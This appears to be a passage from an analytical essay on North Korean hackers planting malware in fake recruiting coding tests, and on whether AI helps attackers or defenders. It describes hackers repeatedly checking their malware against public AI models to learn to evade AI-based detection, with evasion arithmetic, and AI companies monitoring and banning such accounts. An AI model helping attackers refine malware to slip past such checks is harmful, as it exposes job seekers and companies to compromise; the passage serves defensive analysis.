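The minimum is probably rising, but there is little public proof that AI has made North Korea's best operations much more capable. If AI mainly helps weaker hackers, it could also narrow the gap between North Korea and China, which would make North Korea's record a closer estimate of what China can do. That record would still be a minimum unless North Korea overtook China.

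### Does AI help defenders as much?

AI has already helped expose some of HexagonalRodent's attacks. Hutchins found that several targets had asked AI models to check the coding tests they received, and that leading models could often easily find the hidden malware. Some of these targets then publicly exposed the fake recruiters. But when victims opened the tests on work computers, leading security products didn't raise an alarm until their makers had added the addresses of the hackers' servers.

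The hackers adapted by asking American AI models to check the hackers' own tests for malware, probably to learn how to hide it better. If 80% of targets check a test with AI and the AI finds the malware 90% of the time, 28% of the tests still get through. If the hackers revise their malware until the AI finds it only 40% of the time, 68% get through. An attacker can keep practising against any publicly available model.

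AI companies can make such practice harder by watching for it. Cursor blocked the user that Hutchins reported, and Hutchins notes that in 2025 Anthropic banned several North Korean accounts before they sent any prompts. But companies can't watch a model that runs on the hackers' own servers, like those Genians found at Kimsuky.

Unlike Binance, frontier developers can check incoming code with models they haven't released, which hackers can't practise against. They also control their own computers, so they can require every engineer to use the check, while HexagonalRodent's targets had to think of it themselves. The check could make a fake coding test much less likely to work at an AI developer than at an exchange. It would help less against a tampered coding assistant, because the engineer might never see any new code to check.
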